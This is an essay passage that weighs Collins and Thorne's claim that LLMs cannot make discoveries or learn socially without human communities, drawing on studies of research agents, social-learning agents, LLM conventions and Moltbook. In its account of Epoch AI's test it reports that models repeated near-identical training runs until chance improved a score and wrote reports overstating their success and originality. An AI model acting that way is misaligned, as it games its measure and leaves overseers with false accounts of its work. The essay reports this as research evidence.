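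Small differences between scores mean little because Chandra and colleagues ran each agent only once in each condition. Some of the experts had also used AI tools to work out their solutions, so an answer could have leaked into a model's training data. Leaks are unlikely to explain 49 correct answers out of 50, especially since some of the experts' own solutions were wrong.

### Hypernormal science

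Collins and Thorne can reply that their claim exempts hypernormal science, where researchers fully agree on methods by the time they finish a doctorate and research consists of solving many set puzzles. They give molecular biology as an example, and see no reason why a machine that can master games with fixed rules should not contribute to such research.

The exemption covers the physics problems quite well. Chandra and colleagues call them "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known technique extends an existing result, and say that solving them takes no great originality. But the exemption covers only the individual problems, because theoretical physics as a whole is not hypernormal. Six of the problems were about gravitation and cosmology, close to the field that Collins uses as his main example of science that depends on conversation. Astra solved all six when it could search the web.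 Evidently, a field can contain both calculations that a machine can do and decisions that still depend on what a small group of people think.

Mathematics is harder to explain this way, because mathematicians already agreed on what counts as a proof but had not found the proofs that LLMs have now found. Greater patience alone would hardly explain the LLMs' success, because the number of possible proofs is astronomically large and patience is of little use without a good sense of which ideas are promising. That sense would count as creativity in a person.

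The exemption is circular if a field is judged hypernormal because a machine succeeded in it, since no discovery by a machine could then count against the argument. Collins and Thorne come close to this reasoning when they write that any domain in which computers contribute new knowledge "must be close to being hypernormal". To avoid it, they would have to classify fields or tasks beforehand by a separate standard, such as how often qualified researchers disagree about whether a result is correct.

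A narrower, defensible version of the claim is that LLMs can answer new questions when accepted procedures settle whether an answer is right, but have more trouble when an answer succeeds only if it persuades a community. This version can be tested, but it no longer implies that LLMs fail whenever nobody has written down the answer. It would also allow deep learning to solve many new problems, because much of science, engineering and medicine consists of problems whose solutions people can check.

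### An earlier dispute over discovery by computer

Sociologists of knowledge had a similar argument about machines in the 1980s. Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and two colleagues wrote programs that found scientific laws in tables of data, and described the programs in a 1987 book. In his review, *Computerized Creativity*, the philosopher Paul Thagard called the book an exciting demonstration of how fruitful a computational approach to discovery could be.

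Their best-known program, BACON, uses a few simple rules. If two quantities rise together, it divides one by the other. If one rises while the other falls, it multiplies them. If a result stays constant, it reports a law. The table shows how these rules produce Johannes Kepler's 1619 law from the planets' distances from the Sun (D, with the Earth's distance as 1) and the lengths of their years (P).

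| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 1.61 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

A planet's distance from the sun (D) and its orbital period (P) rise together, so the program divides D by P. D/P falls as D rises, so the program multiplies them and gets D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so it multiplies those two and gets D³/P², which is the same for every planet.

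In 1989 the philosopher Peter Slezak used programs that find scientific laws from data to argue against the strong programme. This school in the sociology of science explains scientific beliefs, including true ones, by social causes. A computer has no career, class or political interests. Slezak argued that if it can find Kepler's law from the data alone, social causes are not needed to explain why scientists believe the law.

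Collins answered that people had already done the social part of the work. They had decided that distance and period mattered, left out everything else, and supplied tidy figures. They also recognised the output as an important law. Kepler had to do all this himself, when astronomers disagreed about what the planets orbited. The programs were also weaker evidence of discovery because they found laws that scientists already knew.

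Collins made the stronger argument in this exchange, but part of his answer no longer holds. Nobody knew the answers to the recent mathematical problems, so the people who posed them could not have arranged the data to produce the right result. LLMs also must choose facts and methods from an enormous literature, whereas BACON was given two columns of numbers.

The other part still applies, because people chose the problems. Chandra and colleagues describe calculation as a late stage of research, after someone has built a theory, asked a good question about it, and turned that question into something one can calculate. They add, from their own experience rather than measurement, that AI agents do not seem to share physicists' taste in problems. When asked to suggest new ones, the agents dwell on details that a person might find uninteresting.

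### Research without a set procedure

Two studies from 2026, both in the field of AI, tested agents on more of the research process. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central questions of two papers that were not yet public. One question was about the personalities that LLMs adopt, and the other was about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model was built for. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional computing power to write a paper on each question. Researchers who had worked on the original papers then graded the agent's papers as they would submissions to a leading conference.

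They rejected both, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments, and fixed most of the faults they ran into. Their initial ideas were also close to those of the original researchers. But the agents dropped the ambitious ideas after weak tests on small or artificial data sets. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out basic problems, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking the study.

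Among the recent results, this one best supports Collins and Thorne, although they would expect LLMs to have trouble earlier, in coming up with new ideas. The agents found reasonable ideas for questions whose answers nobody had published, but then misjudged whether a test was good enough and whether the result would interest anyone. Collins thinks people learn such judgement during an apprenticeship in a specialist group.

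Another possible explanation is that it is hard to train models on work that a computer cannot check. Both explanations fit the evidence, but they suggest different remedies, either contact with experts or a better source of feedback. Kirgis and colleagues also note that their test involved only two papers, and that the graders had already answered the question in their own way and knew that a machine had written what they were reading. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar results.

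*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI with a clearer measure of success. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of graphics processor time to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. Their work was compared with a method that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen that paper or had internet access.

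Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its method slowed training. Its gains seem to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reports made the results look more successful and more original than they were. The agents in the other study, however, withdrew claims that their experiments did not support, so not all agents oversell their results.

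The task had a definite score, so a lack of agreed standards alone cannot explain the poor results. But each trial was slow and expensive, and the scores varied by chance, which makes learning from failure much harder than in mathematics.

Epoch AI then tested models that had access to a written answer. The human paper was probably in the training data of GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, and in a separate experiment Fable 5 received its text. Collins and Thorne's account implies that this should have made the most difference, because the missing knowledge was now available in writing. Astra did best, with a method based on part of the published one, while Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the method and gave up after several failed experiments. None of the models matched the original result. Owen and Bye conclude that having ideas and carrying them out are both still obstacles. The laser builders whom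 Collins studied in the 1970s had the same trouble carrying out published instructions.

In both studies, people still chose the question. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (October 2026) describes an agent that picked its own topics and produced five complete papers. AI reviewers rated them as good enough or nearly good enough for a workshop, but below the standard of a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody had calibrated these reviewers against human decisions, so the ratings are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with the physicists' impression that agents are better at answering questions than at finding ones worth asking.

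## Whether machines can learn by taking part in social life

Harry Collins thinks that people learn to judge research by spending years among specialists and that reading cannot replace this. If he is right, AI agents that misjudge their own research need to take part in social life. Researchers have begun to try this, but so far with strangers, simulated guides and other machines instead of communities of experts.

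### What taking part requires

Collins finds that the family, where a person's education begins, and the research team, where it ends, are the same kind of group. Both are small, meet face to face and limit who can join, so a learner does not hear too many conflicting descriptions of the world at once.

Members also have to trust one another, because they depend on observations they cannot check themselves. Collins uses "moral truth" to mean a determination to tell the group honestly what one has seen. Such trust takes time to build, so the conversation has to continue for months or years. Collins and Thorne count emails and text messages as part of the conversation, but only once people have got to know one another in person.

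More experienced members of a group correct a newcomer's mistakes. People also join groups in a certain order, from family to school to profession, so a new physicist already knows what a lie is and how to read an equation.

All this describes how people learn, and a machine may not need every part of it. For example, LLMs became fluent in English without growing up in a family.

### Bringing up a machine

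In the 1960s and 1970s, psychologists raised two chimpanzees, Washoe and Nim Chimpsky, among people and taught them sign language. Collins proposes raising a machine in a similar way. It would live with an ordinary family and hear only what the family told it, because he thinks a narrow upbringing is better. He admits this might not give a machine a moral sense, but finds it hard to see how anything else could.

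Neither ape got very far with language. Collins attributes this to their brains and to their lacking the anatomy needed for speech, but they were learning signs, so the anatomy is a poor explanation. He considers computers more promising, and LLMs have already gone far beyond any ape in their use of language.

A family, however, would supply too little language for current training methods. A household that spoke 50,000 words a day would need about 55,000 years to produce a trillion words, and LLMs train on several trillion. Engineers would therefore have to start with text and add the family later, which reverses the order that Collins considers important.

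Collins and Thorne also describe placing an LLM that understands speech among gravitational-wave physicists, where it might learn from their conversations as Collins did over 45 years. They expect that, like Collins, it would still lack an apprenticeship in physics as a whole before entering the speciality. An LLM has read far more physics than Collins has, so the experiment would help show whether an apprenticeship provides anything that textbooks do not.

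People outside sociology have also suggested this approach. *Shared worlds, shared minds*, a 2025 paper on physically and socially embedded AI, describes learning with people as a third route, between learning from data people have produced and learning by trial and error without them. It compares this to learning a team sport, where a player has to adjust to the other players as well as the ball.

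### Asking strangers about their photographs

The experiment closest to ordinary social life took place on Instagram. *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction* (Krishna, Lee et al., 2022), co-authored by Fei-Fei Li, describes an agent that learned to recognise things in photographs by asking questions of the people who had posted them, such as what kind of flowers were in a vase or what a table was made of. Software extracted answers from the replies, and the researchers used those answers to retrain the agent's vision network.

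The agent had to find questions that were worth asking and that people would bother to answer. Its reward combined the two:

R = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The interaction reward estimates how likely a question is to get an informative answer, based on whether and how people replied to earlier questions. The knowledge reward is high when the vision network's prediction of the answer is uncertain. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two rewards.

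Suppose α is 0.5, so that a question's overall score is the average of its interaction and knowledge scores. A question about the colour of a shirt might score 0.6 for interaction but only 0.1 for knowledge, an average of 0.35. A question about whether a tool suits left-handed people might score 0.05 and 0.9, an average of 0.475. A question about the kind of flower might score 0.4 and 0.7, giving the highest average of the three, 0.55.

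Over eight months the agent asked about 236,000 questions and received about 70,000 answers. The share of questions that got an informative answer rose from 22% to 33%. When people edited the agent's questions to make them more appealing, the share was 37%, so the agent came fairly close to human skill at getting informative answers. The accuracy of its vision network rose from 18.13% to 39.44% on a separate set of questions about social media pictures.

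Krishna and colleagues also ran versions with only one of the rewards. The version rewarded only for gaining knowledge asked 274,893 questions, which were longer and harder, and got about 30,000 answers. Its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. The version rewarded only for getting a reply got the most answers, but it kept asking about colours and the time of day, which did not improve its vision.

The same number of labels from existing collections raised accuracy only from 11.24% to 17.45%. Part of the advantage must come from the training and test pictures both being from social media, but that similarity is also a benefit of learning in the setting where the knowledge will be used.

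This experiment combined perception with social learning, and both improved. But the agent generally dealt with each person only once, so it had no chance to build trust or learn how a particular group talks. It learned, roughly, how to get a quick answer from a stranger. Paid workers also checked every question before the agent posted it, so some of the tact in its questions came from them.

### Remembering what a guide did

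Learning from one guide for longer is closer to an apprenticeship. In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) trained an agent at Google DeepMind to learn a route from an expert and keep following it after the expert had left. The agent moves around a simulated landscape of coloured spheres, earning a point for entering a sphere in the right order and losing one for a mistake. The order changes from episode to episode, and the agent isn't told what it is. Five spheres allow 24 possible circuits, and the correct one counts in either direction, so a random guess has a one in twelve chance of being right.

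The researchers never rewarded the agent for copying the expert, a simple program that had access to the order and disappeared at random. They gave the agent a memory, trained it to keep track of the expert, and gradually made the landscapes harder. The agent scored nothing if the memory, the expert or the tracking was removed.

To measure how much the agent learned from the expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues compared its score with the expert present throughout (A<sub>full</sub>), present for the first half (A<sub>half</sub>) and absent (A<sub>solo</sub>). With E as the expert's own score, the measure is

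CT = ½ (A<sub>full</sub> − A<sub>solo</sub>)/E + ½ (A<sub>half</sub> − A<sub>solo</sub>)/E

An agent that only follows the expert earns the full score while the expert is present and nothing after the expert leaves, so its CT is ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75. An agent that also remembers the route has a CT of 1. In a simple landscape, the agent first learned to follow the expert and then to remember the route, and its CT approached 1. With more training, it began to work out the order by trial and error without the expert, and then completed the circuit more efficiently than the expert did.

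Another test confirmed that the agent was copying the expert. The expert showed one of the two correct directions, and in 1,000 trials the agent always completed the circuit in that direction. But when the expert demonstrated a wrong route, the agent followed that too, and kept following it after the expert had left. It had trained only with good experts, so it had never needed to learn which experts to follow. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with a mixture of good and bad experts, which would address one of the conditions on Collins's list.

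The apprenticeship was also short and one-sided. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, explains that the network's weights stay fixed while the agent learns a route, so nothing carries over to the next episode. In some tests, the human expert the agent watched was a recording of a member of the research team, so the expert could not notice and correct the agent's mistakes.

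### Conventions among copies of a model

Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge requires a group with its own customs, and LLMs can develop very simple customs among themselves. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each round, two random players each chose one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each player had a record of its last five rounds but no information that it belonged to a larger group.

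At first the players rarely matched. But with three of the four models tested, the whole group had settled on one letter by about round 15, although nobody had chosen the letter or told the group to agree. Groups of 200 players also reached agreement.

The group also developed a preference that its members had not shown on their own. In a version with only the letters Q and M, players of one model chose M 50.8% of the time in their first round, no different from chance. By the third round the figure was about 56%, because the players reacted differently to mirror-image histories. After one pair of failures a player chose M 84.8% of the time, but after the same failures with the letters swapped it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Differences like this pushed groups towards M. A researcher who tested the model only in its first round would have missed the bias.

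Conventions could also change. Ashery and colleagues added players that always chose the other letter and counted how many it took to convert the rest. The share needed ranged from 2% (one player in a group of 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter. In a comparable experiment with people, the threshold was about 25%.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the models may be reproducing what they learned from their training data, since the naming game is a classic experiment. The *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) answers that players have to adapt to choices that others make during the game. Both points can be true, because a model may have learned from its training data that copying a successful partner works, but it could not have learned from any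 text which letter this group would adopt.

Agreement is weak evidence of social understanding, though, because players in a mathematical model who follow a few fixed rules reach it in much the same way. The LLM players were also copies of one model, and their convention had no meaning beyond the game. The experiment shows that LLMs can form and pass on a convention, but it did not test whether they can learn when to bend one, which Collins considers the hard part.

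### A social network for machines

A much larger group formed in late January 2026 with the launch of Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents. The agents are also used elsewhere, for example to write programs or act as personal assistants, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). On Moltbook they post, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. Within weeks the site listed more than 2.8 million agents and 12 million comments.

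Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether the agents had a lasting influence on one another. They measured how similar posts were using a program that turns each post into a list of numbers representing its meaning. If an agent learns from votes, its next ten posts should be more like the popular ones among its last ten and less like the unpopular ones. The agents' posts did not show this pattern, and the results were much the same when the votes were shuffled at random. Commenting on a post also did not make an agent's next 20 posts more like it.

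The most influential agents on the site changed from day to day. When Li and colleagues posted questions asking which users or posts mattered most, the agents disagreed and sometimes referred to things that did not exist. The researchers conclude that a large population and frequent interaction are not enough for socialisation.

*MoltNet* (2026), which studied 148,000 agents over a month, reports different results. After an agent's post received many upvotes, the agent posted more often, and its later posts moved further from its original personality. Agents adopted the habits of particular communities and objected when others broke them. Hostile posts early in a discussion made later replies more hostile, although agents usually withdrew instead of escalating a quarrel.

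The two studies measured different things, so both may be right. Li and colleagues looked for changes in what agents wrote about, while some of the effects in *MoltNet* were in how often they posted and how they behaved within a community. An agent could learn that a community expects a certain kind of greeting and keep writing about the same subjects. Li and colleagues also compared the agents with chance rather than with people on a similar site, and people may not change their interests after a few weeks on Reddit.

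Moltbook is an imperfect experiment for other reasons. It listed more agents than posts, so most agents had written little or nothing. People may also have written some of the posts. *Form Without Function* (2026), another study of the site, cites an article in which the security company Wiz described an exposed database with millions of access keys and, in the title, called Moltbook a network that "any human can control". Most importantly, the agents were mostly learning from other newcomers, while Collins wants machines to join groups whose members already know something.

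### What a machine keeps

The experiments differ most in what remains after the contact ends.

| Experiment | Whom the machine learned from | Source of correction | What it kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram agent | Strangers, usually once each | Answers and silences | Retrained weights |
| Route-following agent | One guide, for one episode | Points in the game | Nothing after the episode |
| Naming game | Copies of itself, for many rounds | Points for matching | Its last five rounds |
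| Moltbook | Other agents, for weeks | Votes and comments | Each agent's stored memory |

None of these machines moved through a series of social groups, as a person moves from family to school to profession. The route-following agent moved from easy landscapes to harder ones, but it never joined a second group. None of the machines had to earn anyone's trust. The naming game had a fixed set of members, but there were no outsiders to exclude and nothing to protect from them.

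Memory affects all the other conditions, because a machine that forgets everyone it meets cannot build trust or keep what it learns from a correction for long. The simplest kind of memory is the text of the current conversation, which an LLM can use until the conversation ends. Software can also save notes and give them back to the model later. GPT-6 Astra did much better on the ARC-AGI-3 games when it could keep its earlier reasoning, so this kind of memory can help a lot within a task.

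Notes are especially limited for social learning because they record what someone has put into words, and much of what a group knows is tacit. A note can record that physicists ignore a certain author, but it can hardly convey how strange a new idea may be before they stop listening. Saved conversations would preserve more, since LLMs can pick up a pattern from examples without stating it, but years of meetings would probably be too long to process at once. The obvious way to store such knowledge is to change the weights, which is how LLMs acquired their tacit knowledge of language.

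Developers still generally release an LLM with fixed weights and improve it by training a new version. They can include users' conversations in that training, but the new version learns from many strangers at once, more like the Instagram agent than an apprentice. The systems of 2026 can therefore remember a colleague's remarks, but working with people does not gradually change them in any deeper way.

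Collins found it strange that ChatGPT's training had stopped in 2021 and that it kept no memory of a conversation after it ended. He thought the great advantage of neural networks over hand-written rules was that they could keep up with a changing society. His word processor did better in a small way. After he typed a few sentences about an invented country called "typlop grubston", it soon began to suggest the name.

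He suspected that the developers had given up this advantage because they could not control what a model would learn. They had some reason for caution. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day, after Twitter users had got it to post racist messages. Tay learned from talking to people, but not within a bounded group or from trusted adults. Collins's conditions describe how human groups keep newcomers from learning the wrong things, so they are useful to engineers even if a machine could learn without them.

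### Machines with a habitus

Massimo Airoldi, a sociologist at the University of Milan, thinks machines are already socialised. His book *Machine Habitus* borrows a term from the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, who used "habitus" to mean the tastes and tendencies people acquire from their social background. Someone from a musical family, for example, may feel at home in a concert hall without having learned any rules about how to behave there. Airoldi defines a machine habitus as the "cultural dispositions and propensities encoded in a machine learning system" by its data.

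As Rödl explains in a review of the book, Airoldi compares training on a large, general collection of data to primary socialisation. Secondary socialisation comes later, when the system adapts to particular users, as a music service does when it learns what someone likes. The system then influences people's tastes, which produce the data for the next round of training. Aalto University's *Machine Habitus*, the summary of a talk by Airoldi, calls such systems "socialized agents" that help reproduce cultural patterns and inequalities.

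Airoldi thus finds primary socialisation where Collins says it is missing. Part of the disagreement is about words, because Airoldi does not think the machines understand anything. A music service can have a habitus in Airoldi's sense if it has learned that listeners in one district prefer jazz, even though it could not discuss jazz with them. Collins sets a higher standard because he requires the ability to become fluent in a group's ways.

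But Airoldi is right that a machine that has learned people's habits and affects what they do next already has a social role, even if no one has deliberately included it in social life or raised it like a child. His theory therefore explains how machines affect society better than it predicts what they will be able to learn.

### Libraries and newcomers

Other social scientists reject the comparison with a person. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models belong with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which all let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, sums up what thousands of buyers and sellers know but leaves out most of the detail. A large model similarly sums up a huge body of text and pictures, and can also rearrange it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help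 with a job application letter is drawing on the work of thousands of earlier applicants and millions of other letter writers.

In a 2025 blog post, Cosma Shalizi describes LLMs as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval". *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay by Farrell and Shalizi, calls it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.

Farrell and colleagues agree with Collins that the knowledge in LLMs comes from people, but draw a different conclusion. Collins treats an LLM as a badly brought-up newcomer that a better upbringing might improve. They see it as more like a library, which can't learn by taking part in social life. They write that human beings perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise these models as evidence comes in, and set themselves new goals. They see no reason in principle why a machine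 could not do this one day, but in March 2025 they thought all such systems were still very far from it.

The comparison with a library fits a trained network better than it fits the agents that developers now build from such networks. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, agents try actions in an unfamiliar setting, guess the rules and drop the guesses that fail. They are doing, on a small scale, most of what Farrell and colleagues say a cultural technology cannot do. The exception is setting new goals, since people designed the games and told the agents to play them.

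Farrell and colleagues also suggest building "society-like" systems in which models with different perspectives debate one another. Their theory does not require these models to be agents. But if the models remembered the debates and changed their behaviour as a result, it would become harder to distinguish this from a simple form of social learning.
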